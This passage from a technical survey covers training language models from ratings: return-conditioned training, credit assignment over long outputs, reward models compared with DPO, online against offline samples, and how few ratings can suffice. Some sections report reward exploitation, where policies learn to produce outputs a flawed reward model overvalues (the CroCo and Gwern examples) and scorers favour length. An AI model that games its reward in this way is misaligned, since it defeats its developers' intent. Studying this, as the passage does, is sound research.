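For ten steps, with ε = 0.001 and 10% of trajectories reaching the target (α = 0.1), the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible return of 10. If only 1% of trajectories reach the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return.

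Each condition is necessary. Without coverage, the formula divides by zero, and when coverage is low, most of the trajectories that reached the target may have done so by chance. In the simplest counterexample, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains returns of 1, but a model conditioned on a return of 1 still averages only ε. Consistency matters when rewards arrive during the trajectory. If an agent's target is a total of 3 and it already has 2, the target must drop to 1, or the agent will imitate trajectories that received 3 from that point on. With a single rating at the end, this condition holds automatically.

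The theorem compares the model's return with the target return, so a model conditioned on a mediocre return will achieve a mediocre return. To obtain the best policy, a developer has to know the best achievable return from each starting state, and the dataset has to contain it. This is a problem for ratings because prompts differ in difficulty. The dataset may contain many responses rated 5 out of 5 for easy questions and none for hard ones.

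### Lucky ratings

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5. A careful answer always gets a 4. A risky one gets a 5 one time in five and a 1 otherwise, so it averages 1.8. Every 5 in the dataset belongs to a risky answer, so a model asked for a 5 writes only risky answers. This is true even if 99% of the samples are careful answers, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

With equal numbers of both kinds, other conditions do better:

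| Condition | Share of careful answers | Average rating from new raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.9 |
| Good, assigned with probability (rating − 1)/4 | 79% | 3.5 |
| Rating of 4 or 5 | 83% | 3.6 |
| Rating of exactly 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Rating of exactly 5 | 0% | 1.8 |

Weighting can fail in the same way. If reward-weighted regression uses individual ratings, the risky answers get more total weight than the careful ones when β is below about 0.62. Averaging the ratings of each kind of answer first, as DRO in effect does, avoids this.

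The random marks in the table follow a proposal in Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), which proves that exact conditioning on a good-or-bad mark never lowers the chance of a good mark. When ratings set the probability of that mark, as in the table, the average rating can't fall either. The request for a 5 is consistent with this proof, since it doubles the share of 5s from 10% to 20%. It fails because the share of 5s is a poor measure of the average rating.

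A moderately high threshold can still be useful. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which 99 averaged 0.5 with mostly extreme outcomes and one reliably gave about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds were much more effective than random marks at finding the reliable option. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile options and made the average outcome worse than with no conditioning.

Sometimes no target works well. In another example from Brandfonbrener's team, with ε = 0.1, the good action makes up 10% of the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while the bad action makes up the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each half the time. Its success rate rises from 18% to 50%, but always picking the good action would give 90%. Sampling again and rating the new outputs, as Quark does, would allow a second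 round of conditioning, which would raise the rate to 82%.

The gain from conditioning depends on how much the chance of success varies between responses. Russo showed that, for a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of those chances divided by the square of their mean. In the report's toy case, the variance is 0.078 and the mean is 0.54, so the relative gain is 27%, and the good token raises the chance of a good rating from 54% to 69%. If two equally common options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. A dataset of any size will therefore barely change the model if its responses have nearly equal chances of success.

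Russo points out that this failure is easy to detect. The relative gain also equals the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one, which is the variance of the ratio of their probabilities. A developer can estimate this divergence from the two models and the existing successful samples, without collecting new ratings. The equality holds for exact conditioning, and Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

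### Luck in the rater and luck in the world

Once a token is chosen, the software always appends it to the text, so this step involves no luck. Sampling makes the choice of token random, but that randomness is part of the policy, so training can change it. For a single answer, the only luck is in the rating. A program that always gives the same text the same score removes that too, although the score may still be wrong. With human raters, a developer can reduce it by averaging several ratings of each answer.

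When an agent browses websites, calls tools or talks to users, its results also depend on luck. A search engine may return the right page by chance, or a user may volunteer the missing detail. The agent's actions then get a high rating for a result they did not cause. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives conversation as an example of a task with this kind of randomness, though its experiments used only games.

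Their simplest game has three actions, which the data-collecting policy chose equally often. One always returns 1. A second returns 1 half the time, but its losses the rest of the time bring its average down to −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 picks this second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, even with infinite data.

They explain that filtering a dataset for high returns removes the gambles that failed, so gambling appears always to succeed. They prove that a model can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a trajectory reached it gives no information about how the environment will behave next. The expected return of the agent's behaviour meets this condition, but the return a trajectory actually achieved usually does not.

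Their remedy, ESPER, learns to sort trajectories into clusters. Training penalises any clustering that helps a second network predict the world's random responses, so the clusters reflect what the agent did. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its cluster and trains the usual conditional model on these averages. In the example with careful and risky answers, this would relabel every risky answer as 1.8, so a request for a high rating would select the careful ones.

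The table shows each method's best average result, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns the value of each action instead of conditioning on returns.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four baseline is uncertain because the paper's text puts its average at no more than 0.2, while the results table gives 0.8. The 2048 result is clearer. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames didn't improve the Decision Transformer, while ESPER came closer to its targets.

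ESPER is less simple than conditional training because it has to learn to predict both the world and the returns. Predicting how a website or a user will respond is much harder than predicting the next board in 2048. Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail where the network can't learn a decent model of the world, and their results don't show that it would work for language-model agents.

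### Combining good parts of different samples

A dataset may contain every part of a good solution without containing a complete one. One answer to a mathematics problem might have the right equations but an arithmetic mistake, while another has the wrong equations but correct arithmetic. Both get a low rating. Researchers call the ability to combine the good parts stitching.

Conditional training can't in general combine parts of different runs into a better plan, as Brandfonbrener's team shows with a two-step problem. Suppose a coding agent's dataset has two kinds of runs. Some begin with a bug report, open the right file half the time, and always write a bad patch. Others begin with the right file already open and always write a good patch. The best plan from the bug report is to open the right file and write the good patch, but no run does both.

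If the developer asks for a successful run starting from the bug report, the formula divides zero by zero, because every run that began there failed. If the developer asks for a failed run, the model opens the right file half the time, as in the data. Dynamic programming would solve the problem by working backwards. Opening the file would be assigned value because a good patch is possible once the file is open. This requires estimating the value of an unfinished run, which a single rating at the end doesn't supply.

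A network might generalise well enough to stitch anyway, so the team tested this with a simulated dot that had to get around a wall. In an easy version, a model that saw only the current position did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer, which sees the whole history, failed completely because every trajectory in the data that began at the start ended in the wrong place. In a harder version with distracting trajectories, both conditional models failed, and one of the dynamic-programming methods also struggled.

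Language models also condition on the whole history. A pretrained model may recognise that two different texts have reached the same point in a problem, which the small networks in this experiment could not learn to do. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how well language models stitch.

### Exponentially rare successes

Even in a deterministic world, the dataset may have to be impractically large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which the agent first chooses between two routes, and the data contain each equally often. On the better route, the right action earns a reward of 1 at each step, but the policy that collected the data takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse route, the right action earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time. On either route, the agent earns nothing from its first wrong action onward.

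Most moderate returns in the dataset come from the worse route, because long runs of right actions are much more common there. A return of 5 takes five right actions on the better route and ten on the worse one, but it is still about 98 times as likely to come from the worse one. Asking the model for a return of 5 therefore leads it to take the worse route. Only a target above H/2, where H is the number of steps in the task, makes the model favor the better route, because the worse route cannot produce a return that high. Collecting a single trajectory with such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) samples, or ten billion for a task of 20 steps.

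Dynamic programming avoids this because it needs examples of each useful step rather than of a whole successful run. In *A Tutorial*, Che (2025) calls the usual requirement single-policy coverage, which means the dataset must include, often enough, every state and action that a good policy would visit. The method also needs a network that can represent the right values, and Che lists cases where the data are adequate but no algorithm succeeds with a reasonable number of samples.

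The type of reward also affects coverage. In another test with the simulated dot, the team collected 100 random walks of 400 steps and scored them with different rewards. When the dot earned points for being near the goal, conditional training did well, though not as well as the best dynamic-programming method. When the dot lost points in a ring around the goal, almost no walk had a positive return, and the conditional models never learned to get one.

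On standard simulated-robot datasets, dynamic programming usually did better, particularly in mazes that required stitching. Conditional training did better on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, where some value-based methods became unstable.

### One rating for a long output

A single rating for a long response or agent run has the same coverage problem. If a task requires 50 correct steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, about one run in 194 succeeds, compared with about one in 70,000 at 80% per step. With unlimited data, one rating per run would be enough, since successful runs contain only correct steps. But a dataset of 10,000 runs would contain about 50 successes at 90% per step and probably none at 80%.

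The failed runs contain many correct steps, but the rating doesn't identify them. If an agent makes its only mistake at step 49, filtering discards the 48 good steps before it, and conditional training places them all after the token that marks a run as bad. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where spreading one reward evenly over dozens of actions credits and blames the wrong ones.

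Small training errors also matter more in longer responses. Russo proves that, for text, the success rate of an imperfectly trained model differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss over a whole response. An excess of 0.001 per token gives a limit of about 22 percentage points for 100 tokens and 71 points for 1,000, though the actual difference may be much smaller.

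A natural remedy is to rate each step. Korbak's team similarly tagged every sentence in its pretraining data for toxicity, but a rater can judge toxicity from the sentence alone. Whether a step in a proof is useful depends on where it leads, so the rater needs a way to recognise progress.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use a reference solution for this, from which a language model lists the important intermediate results. During training, the policy writes new attempts. Software splits each attempt into segments, and a segment earns a reward for every listed result it is the first to reach. Reaching the final answer earns credit for all the results, even those the attempt skipped. Without this rule, an attempt that found many intermediate results but no answer could score higher than a correct attempt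 that took a shortcut.

Fu's team analysed tasks with n parts, each solved with probability p. If only complete success earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks as p^(n/2). If the reward is the fraction of parts solved, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, rewarding final answers made no progress, while segment rewards raised the success rate. This experiment provides direct evidence from language models, but the policy wrote new text throughout training, so it doesn't show how much step ratings would improve training on a fixed dataset.

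*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared mathematics reward models trained on ratings of individual steps with ones trained on ratings of whole solutions. Each model picked the best of 500 solutions, and the models trained on step ratings did better at every dataset size. A larger reward model supplied the step ratings in this comparison. One of the whole-solution baselines used ratings based only on the final answer, which also reward solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

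Researchers disagree about whether step ratings are fundamentally necessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard coverage conditions, learning from outcome ratings needs more data than learning from step ratings by a factor that grows at most polynomially with task length. The paper attributes any gap in practice to the algorithms.

This is compatible with the 10^(H/2) example if an algorithm can infer the value of individual steps from many overall ratings. Conditional training doesn't do this, because it treats each run as a unit. The exponential growth therefore comes from how conditional training uses the ratings, not from the ratings themselves. A polynomial increase can still be large, so a developer who can rate steps cheaply has good reason to do so.

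### Targets above anything in the data

If the requested return is higher than any in the dataset, α is zero, so the theorem provides no guarantee. The result then depends on how the network extrapolates, as it does with missing combinations of scores.

Setting a target return above any in the dataset sometimes works. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reports that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model scored higher than the best episode in its data when given a higher target. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, across nine simulated-robot tasks, the targets that gave the best results were usually above the dataset's maximum. In tasks like running, a higher return may just mean doing the same thing faster, a trend a network can continue.

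Other targets are unrealistic given what has already happened. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of Pong, in which the first player to reach 20 points wins. An agent that has already lost 19 points has almost no chance of achieving a return of 20 from that position. The dataset may contain many returns of 20 from the start of a game but none from this point. A language-model agent that has irreversibly deleted a file would face a similar problem if its prompt still asked for a perfect run.

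*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) uses Brandfonbrener's bound to explain why a Decision Transformer can fail to improve when it is repeatedly conditioned on high returns. Most of its data have low returns, so high returns have almost no coverage, and its new attempts don't supply the missing examples.

A model can also fail to respond to targets that are well within the range of its data. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave several conditional models different target returns in simulated-robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, where the robot is a two-legged runner, the models behaved almost the same whatever the target.

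Q-Align DT trains a second network to estimate the value of each action. During training, it changes the target slightly and compares the estimated values of the actions the model proposes before and after the change. It penalizes the model only when the estimated value moves in the opposite direction from the target, which limits the damage from inaccurate estimates.

Over nine tasks, the typical gap between the requested and achieved score was 9.0 for Q-Align DT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Q-Align DT's best scores totaled 857, compared with 685 for the Decision Transformer and 812 for the strongest rival. A change to the network's architecture helped it track targets, but most of its tracking advantage remained without that change. Another method tracked targets more closely on two of the nine tasks.

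Yang and Zhang also prove that, under idealised assumptions, an extremely high target makes Q-Align DT choose the action with the highest estimated value. This defines what the model does with out-of-range targets, but it then maximises a learned score, which conditional training was meant to avoid. All the experiments used simulated robots, so it is unknown whether the approach would improve control over text.

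Whether a language model can extrapolate to ratings higher than any in its dataset probably depends on how the target rating is written. If each rating level has its own token, the token for a level that never occurred has no learned meaning. A number written in ordinary digits, as in SteerLM, at least allows the network to continue a trend from lower numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) avoids the problem by requesting the highest bin of returns, which always contains some samples. Those samples may all come from easy prompts, however, so a developer also has to check that the top bin includes responses to the kinds of prompts the model will face.

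## What a learned reward model adds, and how few ratings are too few

A reward model lets developers score the policy's outputs during training and label large amounts of unrated text. However, these scores all derive from the original ratings, which developers could also use directly, so it is not obvious why training a reward model should help.

### A detour that adds no information

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) turn this into a precise puzzle. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. A reward model is a function of the ratings, so it can't carry more information about what raters want than the ratings do. New samples from the policy don't add any, because the reward model, not a person, scores them.

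The team also proves that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning produces the same policy as DPO. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences, and that training always finds the optimum. DPO finds the policy π̂ whose implicit reward β·log(π̂/π0) makes the raters' choices most probable. Fitting a reward model r by the same criterion gives r = β·log(π̂/π0). Reinforcement learning on this reward then produces π̂, because π̂ is already the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward.

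In practice, the two methods give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had only one extra linear layer. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those of ordinary DPO, although both versions took the same number of training steps. One round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the original comparisons, without new human judgements.

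### Why judging might be easier than writing

Swamy's team tested several explanations for this gap and found each one incomplete. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. Reward models still had an advantage when all the comparisons came from one policy, so the variety of sources in the human data can't fully explain it. A better KL penalty can't explain the whole gap either, because both versions used the same one.

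On comparisons held back from training, the reward model was the most accurate, followed by a policy trained to act as a reward model, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

The explanation that survived these tests is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples. Finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the first stage of the pipeline finds a simple reward that fits the ratings. Learning this reward adds no information to the ratings, but it narrows the reinforcement learning search to policies that are optimal for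 some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the ratings just as well but are not optimal for any simple reward.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. The team tested two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference summary reappears in the same order. Anything that could compute this score would have to know the reference, and so could write it out. Online training brought no improvement on this task, while another pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly.

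Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first also fits an older explanation based on coverage. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and new samples add less. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap closes with unlimited ratings. When the team trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that even the full dataset was far too small to determine a good policy.

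### Judging well without writing well

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) accept that implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than those of ordinary reward models, but deny that this is because the language model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them.

Their proof relies on the implicit reward being based on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its log ratio rises by 2.3, which can be enough to rank it above every wrong answer, but the model will still almost never write it. The total probability of correct answers need not rise by more than a factor of exp(δ/β) to separate them from wrong answers by a margin δ, however small that probability was at the start.

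They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. However, the Pythia model couldn't write a single valid route.

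Razin and colleagues instead blame the wording of the responses. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, where sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which compete with each other. Making "absolutely" more likely at the start of an answer can make "definitely" less likely, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

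In a small experiment, an ordinary reward model and an implicit one were trained to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still perfect, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In tests with models of up to eight billion parameters, implicit rewards also did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrases and translations, but as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics and code.

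This weakens Swamy's explanation for why reward models judge better, but it doesn't weaken the case for a two-stage pipeline. The model trained on Hamiltonian cycles judged almost perfectly but produced nothing useful, so learning from comparisons alone did not turn its judgement into better outputs. Fresh samples would not have helped either, because none would have been a valid cycle that could be rewarded.

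Judging can be hard for a small model. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on hard-to-check mathematics improved when a 32-billion-parameter language model judged its answers. Training the small model to judge its own answers had limited success and brought no improvement. In Swamy's summarisation experiments, by contrast, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as larger ones. Recognising a good summary may need little ability, but checking a derivation takes about as much mathematics as the derivation contains.

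*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether the standard pipeline or DPO does better also depends on which network is too limited. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the ideal behaviour, the standard pipeline does at least as well as DPO, and giving DPO fresh samples doesn't always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well. The second case is a real possibility, because InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion.

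Shi and colleagues' analysis of limited data favours reward models. They constructed a task in which responses have d features, only k of which affect the true reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, while the error of a reward model restricted to a few features is roughly k·log(d)/n. If ten of 10,000 features matter, the second quantity is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants. They designed the task to show a difference between the methods, so the difference may be much smaller with real ratings.

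### Fixed data against fresh samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reported that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could fully explain the gap. It also found that offline training made policies better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones, while online training did the reverse.

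Swamy and colleagues discuss two other explanations, proposed the same year, for the gap between online and offline methods. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods like DPO need better coverage than online ones, because without it they can't keep the policy close to the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online methods do better when the responses with the highest learned reward lie outside the dataset. Swamy's team accepts that coverage contributes, but notes that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap.

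*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tests how up to date the samples need to be. It compares training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses from the original model, from a copy updated at intervals, and from the current policy. A program compared each math answer with a reference answer, and an existing reward model ranked responses to general instructions. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares responses.

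| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh samples clearly helped, and in mathematics they helped without a learned reward model. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well in mathematics as refreshing them after every update, so rating new responses in occasional rounds may be enough. For general instructions, the reward model ranked both the offline and the fresh responses, so the large gap in that column reflects the age of the samples. Without the reward model, people would have had to rank all the fresh responses.

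*Aletheia* (2026) reports that, among models trained to judge code, GRPO beat offline DPO by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by less than seven at 14 billion. The smallest offline models did worse than random choice, partly because they often failed to give a readable verdict. In theory, the gap can be very large. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, for a method that learns only from the base model's samples, the number of comparisons must grow with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. On-policy DPO with large enough batches avoids this growth rate, because each round improves the coverage of the next.

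Fresh samples can also make results worse if the scorer is flawed. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, reports that offline DPO beat online DPO. It explains that online training rewarded whatever features the reward model overvalued, so the policy produced more of them, and the reward model then scored those responses too. The offline version used the same kind of scorer only once, to label the data before the policy could exploit its errors.

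The other argument for fixed data is that it saves time and compute, especially for agents that need many slow steps to finish a task. To train a research agent, *OffSeeker* (2026) had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. This gave about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO, and the agent never had to act during that training.

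### What developers do now

Published recipes tend to combine these methods instead of choosing one. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 3 models with ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO on fixed pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Those tasks need no learned reward model. For open-ended tasks, NVIDIA's 2024 recipe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human judgements. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both kinds of reward, with a program scoring the mathematics and a reward model scoring everything else. This did better on average than training on either kind alone.

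The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning. It describes the method as mostly reshaping what a model already does, because the comparisons can only cover responses the model produces.

### What a few hundred ratings can reveal

A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 rated samples (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), in which case the ratings contain no information about it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 samples, and collecting ten examples takes about 10,000 on average. If raters find no instance of a bad behaviour in 500 samples, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one response in 170.

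A reward model will score a behaviour that is missing from the dataset, but that score is a guess based on other responses that the network represents similarly. If a language model occasionally gives dangerous medical advice in a warm, clear style, and all the warm, clear answers in the dataset are harmless, the reward model will probably score the dangerous advice highly.

For common behaviours, the number of ratings needed depends on how much the responses' approval rates differ. In the toy case, raters approve of response A 50% of the time and response B 90% of the time. About 17 ratings of each give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If B's approval rate were 55%, it would take about 1,600 ratings of each. Real datasets rarely contain the same text twice, so any such estimate has to combine ratings of different responses. A reward model does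 this automatically by giving similar scores to responses it represents similarly.

Rare behaviour is also a problem when the policy writes its own samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. A seven-billion-parameter model that initially wrote it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The models also differed in other ways, but the team got the same result when they raised and lowered the starting rate within a single model.

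When Clay's team gave models partial credit, scoring each output by how few edits would turn it into the quotation, the models could learn the quotation even if their initial probability of producing it was negligible. A learned reward model could also give partial credit if it scores near misses correctly. Clay's team computed the scores from the target quotation, but a developer with a handful of ratings doesn't have a target to compare outputs with.

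### An experiment with 7,400 ratings

One of the earliest attempts to use RLHF outside a laboratory may have failed for lack of ratings. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen applied OpenAI's published code to GPT-2 models that wrote poetry and folk tunes. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the results. He compared pairs of samples, trained a reward model on his choices, trained the policy against it with PPO, and repeated the process with new samples. After 23 rounds, he had about 7,400 ratings.

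The music seemed a little less repetitive, but in a blind test Gwern preferred the trained model's samples in only 93 of 210 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the test showed no sign of improvement. The reward model was inaccurate, and the policy easily found bad samples that it scored highly.

Gwern suspects that he had too few ratings, and notes that some tasks in the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues needed up to 60,000. But the style tasks in that paper worked with 5,000 comparisons, so the number of ratings alone doesn't show whether he had too few. His samples were up to 256 tokens long, compared with 24 in the style tasks, and a tune's quality is harder to recognise than a cheerful tone. He also mentions poor training settings as a possible cause. OpenAI had written the code for English prose, and it gave a fixed score of −1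 to every sample without a full stop. Tunes in text notation rarely contain full stops, so he couldn't train on music until he removed this rule.

He also considered conditional training, which puts a label such as "5 stars:" in front of each text, but thought it probably wouldn't work because quality is subtler than author or genre. Korbak's team and the SteerLM developers later showed that labels can control toxicity and raise judged quality in chat, though they didn't test anything like musical taste.

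### Making a few ratings go further

When ratings are scarce but unrated text is plentiful, a developer can train a reward model on the rated text and use it to label the rest, which is a form of semi-supervised learning. The language model can then learn from far more text, including prompts that no rater saw. SteerLM's attribute predictor, for example, labeled a dataset that had no attribute scores.

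Labels from a reward model tend to share the same errors. Suppose people rate 500 samples and a reward model with 90% accuracy labels another 10,000. About 1,000 of the new labels will be wrong, twice the number of human ratings. In the toy case, the reward model would label many more flattering wrong answers as good. Keeping only the labels it is most confident about doesn't solve this, since it would be just as confident about those answers. The benefit can also be small. In Swamy's experiment with extra prompts, the reward model labeled the additional data, and the win rate hardly changed.

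A developer could also choose more carefully which samples to rate, concentrating on responses the current policy is likely to write or on those that are hard for the reward model to score. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tested the first idea on data that already had ratings. In each of two rounds, they selected the 2,000 comparisons out of 75,000 whose responses most resembled the policy's own, and trained the reward model on those. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare the resulting policies with one whose reward model was trained on all 75,000.

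Two of the four selection rules won 55% of those comparisons after the second round, and the other two won 41%. One of the rules that won 41% had done best against a policy trained on 2,000 unselected comparisons, winning 59%. Such reversals may be mostly noise, since the experiment used a GPT-2 model of 345 million parameters and a single automatic judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* supports the basic idea with larger models, since judges trained on the policy's own responses were more useful than those trained on responses from a weaker or stronger model.

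The choice of which samples to rate affects conditional training more than it affects reward models. After the good token, a conditionally trained model imitates the good samples in its dataset, so changing the mix of samples changes what the model writes. If the developer of the toy assistant collected three times as many ratings for flattering answers to study them, these answers would go from 17% to 38% of the good samples, and the model would write them about that often after the good token. A reward model estimates the chance of a good rating for each response separately, so extra ratings of one kind only make that estimate more precise. For conditional training, the developer can correct the imbalance by giving the oversampled responses a third of the normal weight.

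### Scoring from a hundred examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to build a scorer from at most 130 rated examples without changing the model's weights. It resembles the activation steering in PALRS, but it steers a model that judges responses instead of one that writes them:

1. The model reads each example together with the question of whether the response meets a given criterion, and the software records the activations at the last token of the question.
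2. The software averages these activations over the examples for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text.
3. A search of 600 steps finds the heads whose averages are most useful for judging.
4. To score a new response, the software inserts the averages at those heads, asks the same question and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

The main test was RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 pairs of responses from which a scorer has to pick the better one. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for two seven-billion-parameter models that handle text and images.

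| Scorer | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to judge, no examples | 57.9 | 72.0 |
| Asked to judge, eight examples in the prompt | 50.7 | 74.6 |
| Activation reward model | 68.8 | 77.2 |

GPT-4o reached 87.6% without any examples, so choosing a stronger judge would have helped more than steering a weak one. The gain was also uneven, with steering lowering Qwen's accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons from 58.6% to 57.1%.

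With so few examples, the averages can capture an accidental feature that the good ones share. PreferenceHack, the paper's test for such errors, may have this problem itself. In one part of it, GPT-4o-mini made every wrong answer longer, to test whether scorers favor length over correctness. The scorer is first given 80 examples from the same part, so it could score well by preferring short answers, without checking any facts. The paper reports that Activation Reward Models beat GPT-4o on this benchmark, but a fairer test would take the examples from one part and evaluate on another, or include correct answers that are long.

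### Ratings against comparisons

Developers who train a reward model must decide whether raters should score responses one at a time or compare them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test the two methods directly on matched data. Annotators scored two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and indicated by how much. The team trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on one kind of judgement or both. The table compares their accuracy on RewardBench with that of the original Llama model acting as a judge.

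| Training data | Overall | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 70.2 |
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Scores on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Comparisons | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Training on scores worked slightly better than training on plain comparisons, but most of that lead disappeared when the comparison training gave strong preferences more weight. Training on both worked best, and further adjusting that model's weights brought it to 94.1%, the highest result on the public leaderboard at the time. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little on a test of this size.

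Scores and direct comparisons agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but they aren't interchangeable. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that reward models were worse when trained on comparisons calculated from scores than on comparisons people made directly. Written reasons didn't help. A model trained to explain its choice before making it scored 88.1%, while the same design trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%.

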